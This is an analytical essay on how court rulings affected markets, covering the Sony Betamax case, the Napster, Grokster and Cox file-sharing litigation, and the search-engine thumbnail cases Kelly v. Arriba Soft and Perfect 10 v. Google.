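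Buyers had little reason to worry about the lawsuit, because the studios had told the public that they would not sue individual owners, as Dunlavey complained at the argument. Recorders were also getting better, and the Museum of Broadcast Communications describes a steady fall in their price from about $1,300. More than six Japanese manufacturers had entered the market by 1981.

The makers' reasons for continuing to sell recorders are less certain. Stopping would not have removed their liability for machines they had already sold, and a maker that stopped alone would have lost its customers to the others. They could also hope to pass a royalty on to buyers if every maker had to pay it. Retailers, manufacturers and sellers of accessories all filed briefs asking the Supreme Court to take the case, which suggests they were worried.

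Sony toned down its advertisements once the litigation began, years before it lost. It had packed a copyright warning in every Betamax carton from the start, but buyers would find it only after paying. The studios' lawyer, Stephen Kroft, said Sony had refused to work with copyright owners on a jamming system to block recording of their programs. He also said that Sony's president had favored a royalty soon after the suit began.

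Sony's falling share of the market had little to do with either ruling. *The Triumph of VHS over Beta* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1991) finds that Sony's Beta format fell behind VHS in 1978, before the trial, though Beta sales kept rising until 1985. *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986* (Ohashi, 2003) attributes much of VHS's success to network effects, meaning that a format became more attractive as more people used it.

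At least one broadcaster, ABC, also expected home recording to survive and planned around it during the second interim period. Dunlavey told the justices that ABC was about to broadcast programs between two and six in the morning for people to record and watch later. Kroft answered that ABC was exploring ways to charge viewers for these programs by scrambling the signal.

### The fight over a royalty

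Congress reacted to the 1981 ruling faster than the market did. Two days after the decision, Senator DeConcini and Representative Parris introduced bills to exempt home video recording from copyright liability. The debate was about payment. The studios' allies did not try to defend a ban on home taping, and *Copyright Law* (Wallace, 1982), a brief for Congress, reported a general consensus that nobody wanted to forbid it.

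In December 1981, Senator Mathias proposed to exempt home users but make manufacturers pay a royalty on every recorder and blank tape. The Copyright Royalty Tribunal, a federal body, would set the rate and divide the money among copyright owners. Representative Edwards introduced a House bill in February 1982, and both proposals soon covered audio recording too. Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, told a House subcommittee that an exemption without payment would take owners' property in violation of the Fifth Amendment.

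The Home Recording Rights Coalition, represented by the lawyer Charles Ferris, wanted the exemption without the royalty. Its case relied heavily on the trial court decision that the Ninth Circuit had just overturned. Ferris asked Congress to follow the trial judge's reasoning and cited his finding that home recording had not harmed copyright owners. The economist Nina Cornell warned that collecting and distributing the royalties would need a costly new program. An advertising executive testified that his industry would keep sponsoring free television because most people would not cut out the commercials when they taped.

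Lobbyists and legislators on both sides expected some bill to pass in that Congress, but none did. In January 1983, Mathias and Edwards introduced another bill, under which the two industries would negotiate a royalty, or arbitrators would set one if the negotiations failed. Congress had not enacted it when the Supreme Court ruled a year later.

The 1981 ruling probably caused this burst of legislation, since the first bills followed within days and their sponsors aimed to overturn it. The ruling also gave the studios bargaining power, because they could now offer to give up a legal claim in exchange for a royalty, instead of asking for payment for something a court had called lawful. However, the pending Supreme Court case gave each side a reason to hold out for a better deal.

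### The studios start selling cassettes

The studios entered the home video market while they were still suing. Universal was already selling films on videodisc at the time of the 1979 trial decision, and planned to release some on disc before they appeared on television. In January 1983, Kroft told the justices that many films shown on television were also available on licensed cassettes or discs. This timing supports Copyhype (2014), which calls the popular account that Hollywood tried to kill home video and then grew rich from it after losing simplistic and inaccurate.

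The studios wanted customers to buy films, but most people preferred to rent. A shop could buy a cassette for about $40 wholesale and rent it out repeatedly, while the studio made at most a few dollars on the sale. The shops relied on the *first sale doctrine*, under which the buyer of a lawful copy may resell or rent it. The Museum of Broadcast Communications credits the trial court with upholding this right, but the Ninth Circuit's list of the trial court's holdings doesn't mention rental, and Dunlavey told the Chief Justice that rented cassettes were outside the case. So the 1981 ruling gave rental shops no direct reason to change.

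The studios asked Congress for a royalty on recording and control over rentals. They also charged a high price for a new film on cassette for about six months, when rental shops were the main buyers, and then cut it to attract households. Unlike a royalty, this pricing did not require help from a court or Congress.

Both sides also used the new cassette market in their legal arguments. Kroft argued that home taping harmed cassette rentals, because a viewer who taped a film off the air had no need to rent it. He also claimed harm to a market that did not yet exist, in which viewers would pay for permission to record. The second claim was circular in the same way as the claims of lost license fees in the photocopying cases. Dunlavey, on Sony's side, had said earlier in the argument that people were building fewer home libraries of recordings because prerecorded cassettes were better.

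### Could a court have enforced the 1981 ruling?

The Museum of Broadcast Communications says the 1981 decision would have been impossible to enforce because recorders had become so common. This is largely right for home users, since the studios could not sue millions of households and said they did not want to. Recorders already in people's homes would also have kept working, whatever a court ordered Sony to do.

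The studios' main targets were the companies that made and sold recorders, of which there were only a few dozen. A court could have barred new sales or allowed them if the seller paid. Kroft favored payment, and told the justices that a ruling for the studios need not end recorder sales. An injunction against new sales would have been unpopular, but a judge could have enforced it with the threat of contempt.

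The justices questioned how a royalty would work in practice. One asked how a manufacturer could know what its customers recorded, and Kroft suggested surveys. He conceded that other copyright owners would also be entitled to royalties, so the trial judge might have had to set payments for a whole industry. Congress was better equipped to do that, through the Copyright Royalty Tribunal. The number of VCR users made a ban on home taping politically and practically unrealistic, but manufacturers could still have faced a charge on each new machine, and more users could even have meant higher damages.

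The trial ruling helped this user base grow because it left sellers free of any court order for two more years. In discussing the first bills, Wallace put the number of owners at about three million, and sales in 1982 brought it to about five million. Still, only an injunction in 1979 could have prevented that growth, and a finding of liability alone might have had as little effect as it did in 1981.

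### What the justices' papers show

Several justices' private papers are now public and can help show whether the number of VCR owners influenced the outcome. The number did help make the case look important. The Disruptive Competition Project's *The O'Connor Papers* quotes a May 1982 memo in which one of Justice O'Connor's clerks listed "the use of VTR's by millions of Americans" and the threat to the industry as reasons to hear the case. The clerk nonetheless advised waiting for Congress. O'Connor voted to take the case, casting the last of the four votes needed. Without her vote, the Ninth Circuit's decision would have stood and the trial judge would have had to choose a remedy.

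After the argument in January 1983, the justices favored the studios six to three despite the numbers, according to Patry's *Justice Blackmun and Sony* (2005). Justice O'Connor was in the majority, and Justice Blackmun began drafting its opinion.

Justice Stevens, who disagreed, argued directly from the number of recorder owners. Litman recounts that Stevens wrote to Blackmun within days that the act's damages provisions would expose consumers and manufacturers to "truly staggering liability." He took this as a sign that Congress had not meant the act to cover home copying. The argument did not win a majority for the general exemption he wanted.

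The votes shifted on the narrower question of who had to prove harm. In June 1983, a justice in Blackmun's majority asked him to accept the trial judge's findings that the studios had not shown any harm. Blackmun thought the person making the copy should have to prove the copy was harmless, and he was reluctant to bring the whole staple article rule into copyright law. He made some changes but refused to go further. "Five votes are not that important to me," he wrote on June 28, and he lost his majority. Patry does not name the justice, but Thurgood Marshall's papers identify O'Connor as the deciding vote.

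The Court heard the case again in October and ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Stevens wrote that recording a program to watch it later was a private, noncommercial use, and that the studios had not shown it was likely to harm them. The recorder was therefore capable of substantial noninfringing uses, so Sony was not liable for selling it. File-sharing companies later relied on the same rule, as the Los Angeles Times' *Betamax Legacy Plays On* describes.

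The findings on harm came from a trial in early 1979, when far fewer people owned recorders. An appeals court must normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, even when it disagrees about the law. At the first argument, Stevens had asked Kroft whether the trial judge's opinion showed that home recording would hurt the studios on balance. Kroft said he did not believe so, and blamed the judge for putting the burden of proof on the wrong side. The 1979 decision had been overturned more than a year earlier, but Stevens still used its findings to make the argument on which he built his majority.

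## Music file sharing: Napster and Grokster, 1999–2005

Napster, a start-up in San Mateo, California, was involved in every search its users made because its own computers kept the list of available songs, whereas Sony had no further contact with a Betamax after selling it. The first ruling against Napster also came with an order that would have closed the service within days. Neither the National Library of Medicine nor Sony had faced an order like that.

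### How the index worked

Shawn Fanning, a nineteen-year-old student, wrote Napster to help his roommate find music in the MP3 format, which shrinks a song to about a twelfth of its size on a CD. According to *After Napster* (Rayburn, 2001), before Napster, websites that offered MP3 files often closed under pressure from the music industry, search engines led to dead links, and people in chat rooms couldn't see which files others had. Fanning released Napster for free in August 1999.

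A user installed Napster's program and put MP3 files in a folder. When the user logged on, the program sent the names of those files to Napster's servers, which added them to an index of the files available from users then online. Another user could type in a song or an artist and get back a list of matching file names. When that user chose one, the servers sent the internet address of the computer holding the file. The two computers then connected directly, so the music never passed through Napster's servers.

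Eighteen record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and music publishers followed a month later. They argued that Napster's users infringed copyright and that Napster was responsible under two theories of secondary liability. Contributory infringement, as courts then understood it, required a company to know of the infringement and materially contribute to it. Vicarious liability required the right and ability to supervise the infringers and a direct financial interest in the infringement.

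The index supported both theories. It made songs easy to find, so Napster contributed to the copying. Napster's staff could also search the listed file names as easily as anyone else, so the company could learn which songs users were sharing and block those users.

### The July 2000 injunction and the stay

On July 26, 2000, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction against Napster, to take effect two days later. Her written opinion, *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2000), followed in August. An expert for the record companies had sampled 1,150 files, and 87% belonged to the plaintiffs or other copyright owners. Napster had acknowledged in an internal document that users were "exchanging pirated music."

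Napster pointed to lawful uses, such as its program for promoting new artists. Judge Patel found that the company had put this program on its website only in April 2000, four months after the lawsuit began. Once the record companies removed established stars from Napster's list of new artists, only 14 of the 1,150 sampled files were left. The program was a response to the filing of the suit rather than to a ruling.

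The injunction barred Napster from helping anyone copy the plaintiffs' music without permission. It covered all the music they owned, including works they had not listed, and made Napster responsible for finding a way to comply. Napster said this would put it out of business. Judge Patel replied that if the lawful uses were commercially significant, an order limited to unlawful activity would not do so.

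She also treated Napster's attempts to cooperate as evidence against it. The company had told her that it was getting better at blocking users whom copyright owners complained about, and she took this as an admission that it could police its service. A programmer planning a rival service could conclude that it was safer to have no means of blocking anyone.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court stayed the injunction on July 28. According to CNNfn's *Napster wins reprieve* (2000), the order would otherwise have shut down the service by 3 a.m. Eastern time the next day. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that took no position on whether Napster broke the law, later objected that Judge Patel had acted without a hearing to test the disputed evidence.

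After the order, traffic to Napster's website rose 71% in less than a week as users hurried to collect music before a shutdown, according to Nielsen NetRatings figures reported by IT World Canada. Website visits do not measure downloads, but Hilary Rosen, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), also thought that copying had increased since the order. The order was meant to reduce copying, but it almost certainly caused this temporary increase by giving users a deadline.

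Scour, a multimedia search engine that the record and film industries had sued a month earlier, welcomed the stay. Its president said that nothing had changed for the company and that he expected the courts to find its service legal. Although no court had ruled against Scour, it laid off most of its staff in September and filed for bankruptcy in October because the lawsuit had made it hard to raise money.

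### Bertelsmann changes sides

The appeals judges heard argument on October 2, 2000. On October 31, before they had ruled, the German media company Bertelsmann announced an alliance with Napster. Bertelsmann owned BMG, one of the five major record companies and a plaintiff in the case. Rayburn reports that BMG dropped out of the lawsuit and that the two companies planned a paid service for BMG's songs. Napster's chief executive, Hank Barry, suggested charging five dollars a month. Bertelsmann also lent Napster money to develop the service. The other major record companies continued their lawsuit.

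The injunction gave Napster a strong reason to look for a license, and the stay left it with a working service to offer in return. If the order had taken effect in July, Bertelsmann would have had much less reason to make a deal. But before any ruling, a Napster planning document had recommended "wooing the industry before we try to undermine it." The ruling may have affected the timing and terms of the alliance more than Napster's willingness to make one.

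### The appeal and the narrower injunction

On February 12, 2001, the Ninth Circuit upheld most of Judge Patel's reasoning but told her to rewrite the order. Judge Beezer explained in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) that Patel had focused too much on how people currently used Napster and not enough on how they might use it lawfully. Under the Supreme Court's *Sony* rule, a court could not assume that a company knew of infringement just because its technology made infringement possible. But Napster knew of specific infringing files and had not blocked the users who supplied them, though it could have.

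Judge Beezer also limited Napster's duty to what it could police through its index. Napster's servers could not read the music on users' computers, so the company could check only the file names. The record companies had to notify Napster of their works and the files containing them before it had to block those files. Napster also had to search its index for infringing songs, though the judges recognized that users chose the file names and often misspelled them.

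Napster had asked for a compulsory royalty instead of an injunction. The court refused because a royalty would let Napster choose between paying and closing, and would force the record companies to do business with it. The court also approved the $5 million injunction bond. Napster said the company was worth $1.5 billion to $2 billion, although Judge Patel had valued it at $60 million to $80 million. By either estimate, the bond would have covered only a small part of the loss if the injunction had wrongly closed the company.

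Some users had already prepared for a shutdown. HITS Daily Double's *Napster Feeding Frenzy* reports that thousands were logging on to independent servers before the appeals court ruled. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Gimme Some Music* lists several other systems that used central servers, including OpenNap, a network of Napster-like servers that Napster did not run.

Judge Patel issued the narrower injunction in March 2001. It required the record companies to supply the title and artist of each work, the names of files containing it and a certificate of ownership, as HITS Daily Double's *Patel Gets Solomonic in Napster Decision* reports. Napster installed filters, but users changed file names to get past them. In early July, Napster went offline to improve its filters. On July 11, Judge Patel told it to stay offline until it could block every infringing file. The Ninth Circuit suspended that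 instruction a week later, but Napster did not reopen the service. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2002, and the case never reached trial.

The July 2000 injunction against Napster never took effect. For the next six and a half months, Napster continued to operate, signed up more users and found a partner among the plaintiffs. It closed because of a later order that an appeals court had already reviewed and narrowed. Studies that treat July 2000 as the date the courts stopped Napster combine the effects of two rulings.

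### Suits against the investors

In May 2000, five months after the lawsuit was filed, the venture capital firm Hummer Winblad bought 20% of Napster for $13 million, valuing the company at $65 million. The lawsuit had therefore not deterred every investor. Joseph Menn, who wrote a history of Napster, told The Register (2003) that he had identified five chances for the company "to go straight."

In 2003, record companies and music publishers began suing Napster's backers, including Hummer Winblad and Bertelsmann, arguing that the investors had effectively controlled Napster and were liable for its infringement. The courts refused to dismiss the claims. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert 2015), a study of venture investment in cloud computing, reports that the investors settled in 2006 and 2007 for an estimated total of more than $100 million. It also quotes a lawyer who said that other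 investment firms responded by reviewing the rights they usually demanded over a company's decisions, since those rights might make them liable for its infringement.

Three years after Judge Patel's first ruling, the suits gave investors a separate reason for caution. Investors now risked losing more than they had invested, so even someone who thought a start-up would probably win in court might decline to fund it.

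### Carrier's interviews

To study how the Napster ruling affected later companies, Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice presidents from technology companies, record companies and venture capital firms. They had worked in digital music when Napster was operating or afterwards, according to *Carrier (2012)*, Copyright Evidence's catalog entry for his article *Copyright and Innovation: The Untold Story*. Carrier chose them for their experience of the events, so they were not a random sample of founders or investors, and they were recalling decisions made about ten years earlier.

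Carrier called the Napster ruling ideal for a natural experiment because it was the first to enjoin a peer-to-peer service. He concluded that it reduced innovation, discouraged negotiation, drove file sharing underground and created a venture capital "wasteland" in digital music. He also concluded that vague law, statutory damages and the threat of personal liability helped the record companies use lawsuits as a business model.

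Interviewees described how these threats worked. One founder said the record companies told him they would sue him personally and that his defense would cost $15 million to $20 million. Another said he was told it was "too bad" he had children who would want to go to college. An interviewee described the suits against Hummer Winblad as a cautionary tale for anyone with a checkbook. According to a law review essay in Jotwell, some interviewees thought the courts had decided *Napster* correctly but objected to the demand that filters work perfectly, which they said made it impossible to offer anything new in digital music.

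Carrier also asked why record companies had been slow to sell music online. His interviewees mentioned the companies' dependence on record shops, the influence of their lawyers, and bonuses that rewarded short-term results. These explanations somewhat weaken the case against the ruling, since the companies might have been slow to license start-ups even if they had lost to Napster.

Mass Law Blog points out that Carrier named his interviewees but did not say who had made which statement, so readers can't check whether a speaker had a grievance. The founders of failed companies had a reason to blame the courts or the record companies. The news item *Innovation trumped by copyright law* (2012) discloses that a Google Research Award funded the research. Google had an interest in the question because it owned YouTube, which the media company Viacom had sued over about 160,000 works. The funding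 is a reason to look for supporting evidence elsewhere, though it does not make the interviews false.

### Replies from Marks and Picker

Steven Marks, the RIAA's general counsel, replied in *Debunking the "Stifling Innovation" Myth* (2013). He called the interviews anonymous and speculative, and pointed to the growth of licensed music. More than 500 digital services existed by then, ten times as many as a decade earlier. US revenue from them had risen from under $200 million to over $4 billion in nine years.

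Marks also cited venture investment after the Supreme Court ruled against another file-sharing company, Grokster, in 2005. Venture capitalists had warned that such a decision would harm investment, but he said investment in media and entertainment then grew by more than 50%. His footnote supports this less strongly than his text suggests, because it was the sector's share of all venture capital that grew by more than half, from 4.6% to 7.1%. Investment in dollars rose 40%, from about $1.41 billion in 2004 to $1.97 billion in 2012. The category also includes many companies unrelated to music.

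Even if all of Marks's figures measured music investment, they would not refute Carrier's main claim, because investment could have grown after 2005 and still been lower than it would have been if Napster had won. The figures do show that *Napster* did not permanently prevent investment in digital music. Marks reports that venture capitalists put more than $1 billion into music companies in 2011 and 2012.

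Marks and Carrier also disagreed about what would have happened if Napster had won. Marks saw no reason for Napster to pay for licenses after a court had declared them unnecessary. In *Copyright and Innovation*, his 2013 response to his critics, Carrier wrote that interviewees from all three groups expected a Napster win to force the record companies into a deal. Marks's point is strong, because a company pays less for permission it does not need. Still, Napster might have paid something for better recordings, early releases or an end to the litigation. Carrier's interviewees had useful experience with such negotiations, but they were predicting the effects of a win that never happened.

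Carrier gave examples of services that had tried to comply with *Napster*. One founder said his service could block close to 100% of the files that the record companies named, but they demanded that none of their music appear. Marks had complained that companies that designed around the ruling made no money for artists. Carrier replied that some might have, if the record companies had let them survive. Mike Masnick, a technology writer who agreed with Carrier, described the companies' lawsuits as the opening move in a negotiation. In *When You Let Incumbents Veto Innovation, You Get Less Innovation*, he wrote that they then asked for large advance payments, high royalties and a share of the business.

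In *Copyright and Innovation* (2013), Randal Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made a different criticism. He accepted that copyright law affects innovation, but thought Carrier had said too little about which rules would be better. Picker distinguished rules that let a new company avoid liability without negotiating, such as the *Sony* rule, from statutory licenses, which let it use works at a price set by law. Rules of the first kind apply regardless of how valuable the copied works are, while the price of a statutory license can reflect their value.

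Carrier answered that record companies would exploit any flexible standard to prolong litigation. He proposed starting with something simpler, reducing statutory damages and personal liability. His answer addresses the threats that the interviewees described most concretely, but it does not settle Picker's question of how far a service should be responsible for its users.

### The dot-com crash

The simultaneous collapse of technology investment is a larger problem for Carrier's conclusion. The Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000, four months before Judge Patel's ruling, and US venture investment fell by roughly 80% between 2000 and 2002. Digital music companies would have had trouble raising money in those years even if Napster had won.

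Carrier's study cannot show how much of the "wasteland" came from the Napster decision, because it does not estimate how far investment in digital music start-ups would have fallen anyway. Suppose these start-ups raised $100 million in 2000 and $10 million in 2002. If their funding would otherwise have fallen by 80%, like the rest of the market, they would have raised $20 million in 2002. The rulings and lawsuits would then account for only $10 million of the $90 million drop. A better test would compare music start-ups with other consumer internet companies that did not depend on copyrighted works.

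Hummer Winblad invested in Napster after the record companies sued, and Bertelsmann lent it money after Judge Patel had ruled. The stay and the hope of a license may have reassured them. The crash cannot explain why investors worried about personal liability, but the suits that made that risk clear came in 2003. The interviews are therefore good evidence that legal threats deterred some investors, but weak evidence that the trial court's first ruling caused the general fall in funding.

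### Removing the central index

Later file-sharing systems had no central index like the one Napster kept on its own servers. In Gnutella, an early example, each computer passed a search request to several others, which passed it on again. Any computer with a matching file replied. In FastTrack, the system behind Kazaa and Grokster, users' faster computers acted as *supernodes*. Each supernode kept a temporary index for the users connected to it and exchanged requests with other supernodes.

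These designs made searching harder. A Gnutella search used a lot of network capacity and might miss a file on a distant computer, while Napster could search one of its indexes directly. But the designs also made it harder to prove that a company knew about specific infringement while it could still prevent it, because a company that merely distributed the software had no list of songs to inspect and often no way to disconnect a user.

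Programmers at a subsidiary of America Online released Gnutella in March 2000, before the first Napster ruling, so the ruling cannot have prompted it. But the record companies had already sued Napster by then, and a central server was clearly an easy target. Developers also had practical reasons to decentralize, since a network without a central server was cheaper to run and had no single point of failure.

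The ruling more clearly influenced the companies that adopted these designs later. StreamCast, which distributed the program Morpheus, planned to attract Napster's users if a court closed the service. One of its proposed advertisements mentioned that possibility and asked, "What will you do to get around it?" *Napster*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business teaching case, notes that the record industry found Napster's many imitators harder to stop.

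Aimster encrypted its users' exchanges and argued that it could not know what they were sharing. A federal appeals court in Chicago rejected this argument in 2003, ruling that a company cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding confirmation of infringement it strongly suspects.

### Grokster and StreamCast win twice

Film studios and record companies sued Grokster, StreamCast and the company behind Kazaa in Los Angeles in October 2001. On April 25, 2003, Judge Stephen Wilson granted Grokster and StreamCast summary judgment on the current versions of their software. The programs had lawful uses, and neither company operated a central index like Napster's. Even if both companies had closed, their users could have kept sharing files. He recognized that the companies might have arranged their businesses to avoid liability while profiting from infringement, but he thought Congress should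 decide whether to change the law.

The Ninth Circuit affirmed his decision in August 2004, three years after it had found Napster probably liable. The change in design had therefore avoided liability in both the trial court and the appeals court.

While courts were ruling in their favor, Grokster and StreamCast kept distributing their programs for free and selling advertising, and neither filtered out copyrighted music. Their victories gave them little reason to add a filter, because it might have given them the control over users that Napster had. StreamCast had also blocked the internet addresses of organizations it suspected of monitoring infringement on its network.

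### Why the labels sued users

The record companies filed their first 261 lawsuits against individual file sharers on September 8, 2003, less than five months after Judge Wilson's decision. Another trial court ruling had made these suits much easier to bring, so the companies may not have turned to users only because they could no longer sue the services. To sue a user, a record company first needed the person's name, which only the internet provider knew. In January 2003, a federal judge in Washington ordered Verizon to identify a subscriber under a quick subpoena procedure that did not require a lawsuit.

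| Date in 2003 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 21 | A trial judge orders Verizon to identify a subscriber |
| April 3 | Record companies sue four students who ran file-sharing services on campus networks |
| April 24 | The same judge rules against Verizon again |
| April 25 | Grokster and StreamCast win summary judgment |
| June 4 | An appeals court refuses to stay the Verizon orders |
| June 25 | The RIAA announces that it will sue individual users |
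| September 8 | Record companies file 261 suits |
| December 19 | The appeals court reverses the Verizon decisions |

The suits against students show that the record companies were turning to individual defendants before they lost to Grokster. The RIAA announced the wider campaign three weeks after the appeals court let the Verizon orders take effect. The Grokster decision probably gave the companies more reason to sue users, since they could not rely on shutting down the services. The Verizon rulings better explain how the companies could sue so many people so quickly.

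Later events also suggest that *Grokster* was not the main cause. The record companies kept suing individuals after the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005, and stopped filing new cases only in 2008, after suing roughly 35,000 people. The reversal in the Verizon case did not stop them either. In January 2004, they began suing unnamed defendants and asking judges to order internet providers to identify them, a slower and more expensive way to get the same names.

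### The Supreme Court reverses

On June 27, 2005, all nine justices ruled against Grokster and StreamCast. They held that a company is liable for *inducement* if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. They did not hold that software without a central index was unlawful.

The Supreme Court cited three kinds of evidence that Grokster and StreamCast aimed to promote copyright infringement. Both companies had tried to attract Napster's former users, neither had developed a filter, and their advertising income depended on heavy use. The Court added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself. The companies had designed their software around the Napster ruling, but their records of why they did so, including their attempts to profit from Napster's closure, became evidence against them.

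The reversal quickly changed the services' conduct, though not uniformly. Grokster closed in November 2005 and agreed to a $50 million judgment. StreamCast kept litigating and lost in the trial court in 2006. LimeWire, a program that used the Gnutella network, kept operating until a court ordered it to stop in 2010. People who already had file-sharing programs could often keep using them, because the design that had protected the companies in 2003 also let the networks run without the companies.

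### The $1 billion verdict against Cox

By the late 2010s, record companies were also pursuing internet providers whose customers shared files. Federal law protects providers from damages for their customers' infringement if they meet certain conditions, including having a reasonable policy for disconnecting repeat infringers. Cox Communications had lost that protection for the relevant period in an earlier case because it had not properly carried out such a policy.

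Sony Music and other copyright owners sued Cox in Virginia in 2018. They had sent Cox more than 160,000 infringement notices, and argued that it kept serving customers it knew were repeat infringers. In December 2019, a jury found Cox liable on both theories of secondary liability and found its infringement willful. The jury awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, as Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy* reports. That is about $99,800 per work, or two-thirds of the legal maximum.

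The verdict showed other providers how large an award could be, though it did not bind them. Charter, which the record companies had sued before the Cox trial, settled in 2022. Grande, a Texas provider, had resumed disconnecting repeat infringers in 2017 after the record companies sued it, so the Cox verdict cannot explain that change. In 2024, Verizon, Altice and Frontier, which all had reason to worry about their own liability, urged the Supreme Court to hear Cox's appeal. The verdict's effect on ordinary users is hard to measure because providers rarely publish their reasons for disconnecting customers.

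The appeals court overturned part of the verdict in 2024. It held that Cox was not vicariously liable, because customers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. It upheld contributory liability but ordered a new trial on damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) reports that both sides then asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The Court accepted only Cox's petition.

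On March 25, 2026, the justices unanimously reversed the remaining finding of liability because Cox had not intended its service to be used for infringement. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the law professor Tyler Ochoa writes that the majority seemingly rejected the test of knowledge plus material contribution, which the Ninth Circuit had used against Napster. A service like Napster could still face claims for vicarious liability, since Napster controlled its index and attracted users with infringing music. Napster's internal documents might also help prove inducement.

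Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but warned that providers now had little reason to keep disconnecting repeat infringers. Providers had spent more than six years deciding how to respond to a verdict that was eventually overturned. Those that settled during that time ordinarily could not recover what they had paid.

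## Search engines: thumbnails, stored pages and scanned books, 1999–2015

A search engine has to copy the pages it lists, whereas Napster never stored the music its users exchanged. Search companies copied pages first and let website owners object afterwards. American trial judges mostly approved this practice. When one ruled against Google in 2006, the company seems to have changed its image search very little. A Brussels court also ruled against Google that year, and within weeks the company removed the newspapers in the case from its Belgian services.

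### Why indexing requires copying

A search engine answers searches from an index built in advance, because it cannot go through the whole web each time someone types a question. A program called a *crawler* follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds. The search engine uses these copies to build the index, which lists the pages on which each word appears.

Search companies keep *thumbnails*, which are small, low-resolution copies of pictures, on their own computers. Judge Howard Matz of the US District Court for the Central District of California calculated in a footnote to his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Perfect 10's Motion* (2006) that shrinking a picture from 1,024 by 768 pixels to 150 by 112 removes 97.9% of its pixels. Google's software could not recognize pictures at the time, so it matched searches to the text around each picture.

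A *cached page* is a stored copy of a page as the crawler found it. Users could open it if the original had changed or its site was down. Google's cached pages contained text but no pictures.

An *inline link* makes the user's browser fetch a picture from another site and show it as part of the current page. When someone clicked a thumbnail in Google's image search, a window opened with information from Google at the top and the original web page below. The full-size picture came directly from the other site, although it appeared inside Google's window.

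Since 1994, website owners had been able to keep crawlers away with a file called robots.txt. A later signal, the "noarchive" tag, let a page appear in search results without a cached copy. The large search engines honored both signals voluntarily. This system is called *opt-out* because the search engine copies a page unless the owner objects, whereas copyright law normally requires permission first.

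### Kelly v. Arriba Soft

Leslie Kelly, a photographer of the American West, sued the image search company Arriba Soft in April 1999. According to the US Copyright Office's *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corp*, Arriba had made thumbnails of 35 of his photographs. In December 1999, a federal trial judge in California ruled that Arriba's copying was fair use.

The Ninth Circuit agreed about the thumbnails in February 2002, but held that Arriba infringed Kelly's right to display his work publicly when it used inline links to show his full-size photographs. It withdrew that opinion in July 2003. The revised opinion, which the Congressional Research Service's *"Fair Use" on the Internet* describes, left the question of inline links open because neither side had asked the trial judge for summary judgment on it. The court still approved the thumbnails, and that ruling bound trial courts throughout the western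 states.

Arriba changed the way it displayed full-size pictures in July 1999 and again some time after August 2000. Both changes came before the 2002 opinion, so it cannot have caused them. The lawsuit may have prompted them, or Arriba may have been improving its product.

The 1999 ruling may have reassured other companies. Google launched its image search in July 2001, while Kelly's appeal was pending. But the search engine AltaVista had offered image search since 1998, so companies were willing to enter this market before any court had approved it. Google was still using inline links in 2006, so the 2002 opinion had no lasting effect on its design.

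### The 2006 ruling against Google's thumbnails

Perfect 10 published an adult magazine and ran a subscription website. Google did not index the website's password-protected pages, but it did index other sites that had copied Perfect 10's pictures without permission. Perfect 10 could not opt out of this indexing, because a robots.txt file applies only to the site that hosts it. It sued Google in November 2004 and later asked for a preliminary injunction.

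On February 17, 2006, Judge Matz ruled that a company displays a picture, for copyright purposes, only if its own computers store the picture and send it to the user. This became known as the *server test*. Under this test, Google did not display the pictures it linked to inline, but it did display the thumbnails, which were therefore lawful only if they were fair use.

*Kelly* strongly supported fair use, but Judge Matz found two differences. Google placed advertisements on other companies' websites through its AdSense program and shared the revenue, so it could profit when a thumbnail led a user to an infringing site. AdSense had brought in $630 million in one quarter of 2005, although a much smaller, unmeasured share came from infringing sites. Perfect 10 had also begun licensing small pictures for mobile phones, and sold about 6,000 a month in the United Kingdom. Users could save Google's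 free thumbnails instead of buying these pictures. Perfect 10 had signed that license in early 2005, after it sued Google, so a licensing market that developed during a dispute became evidence of harm, as in the course pack cases.

In February, Judge Matz told the two sides to propose the wording of an injunction, but he did not order any changes then. He issued the injunction on May 8.

| Date | Event | Google's obligations |
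|---|---|---|
| February 17, 2006 | Judge Matz finds that the thumbnails probably infringe | None yet |
| May 8, 2006 | He issues the injunction | Stop showing thumbnails of Perfect 10's pictures and help build a system for reporting them |
| June 15, 2006 | He temporarily stays the injunction | Disputed |
| May 16, 2007 | The Ninth Circuit vacates the injunction | None |

The injunction covered only Perfect 10's pictures. Google could keep showing thumbnails of everyone else's and linking to sites that displayed Perfect 10's full-size pictures without permission. Judge Matz refused an injunction against Amazon, which passed on Google's search results.

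The two sides disagreed about how much of the injunction the stay suspended. Perfect 10's lawyer, Jeffrey Mausner, argued in *Declaration of Jeffrey N. Mausner in Support of Perfect 10's Motion* (2010) that it suspended only the duty to remove pictures. Google's lawyers treated the whole injunction as suspended, and the Ninth Circuit later described the stay without mentioning any exception. However, Google had asked for only a partial stay, which gives Mausner's reading some support. On either reading, the full injunction was in force for only 38 of the 453 days between Judge Matz's ruling and the reversal.

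Google and Perfect 10 never built the reporting system. Emails attached to the *Declaration of Jeffrey N. Mausner in Opposition to Google's Three Motions* show that Mausner, Perfect 10's lawyer, asked for a proposal three days after the injunction and again two weeks later. In August, he complained that Google was still showing thousands of his client's pictures. Google sent a proposal on November 6, nine days before the appeal hearing, and he objected to parts of it. According to Mausner, Google did nothing more about the system after the hearing. He represented one side, but the replies from Google's lawyer confirm much of the delay.

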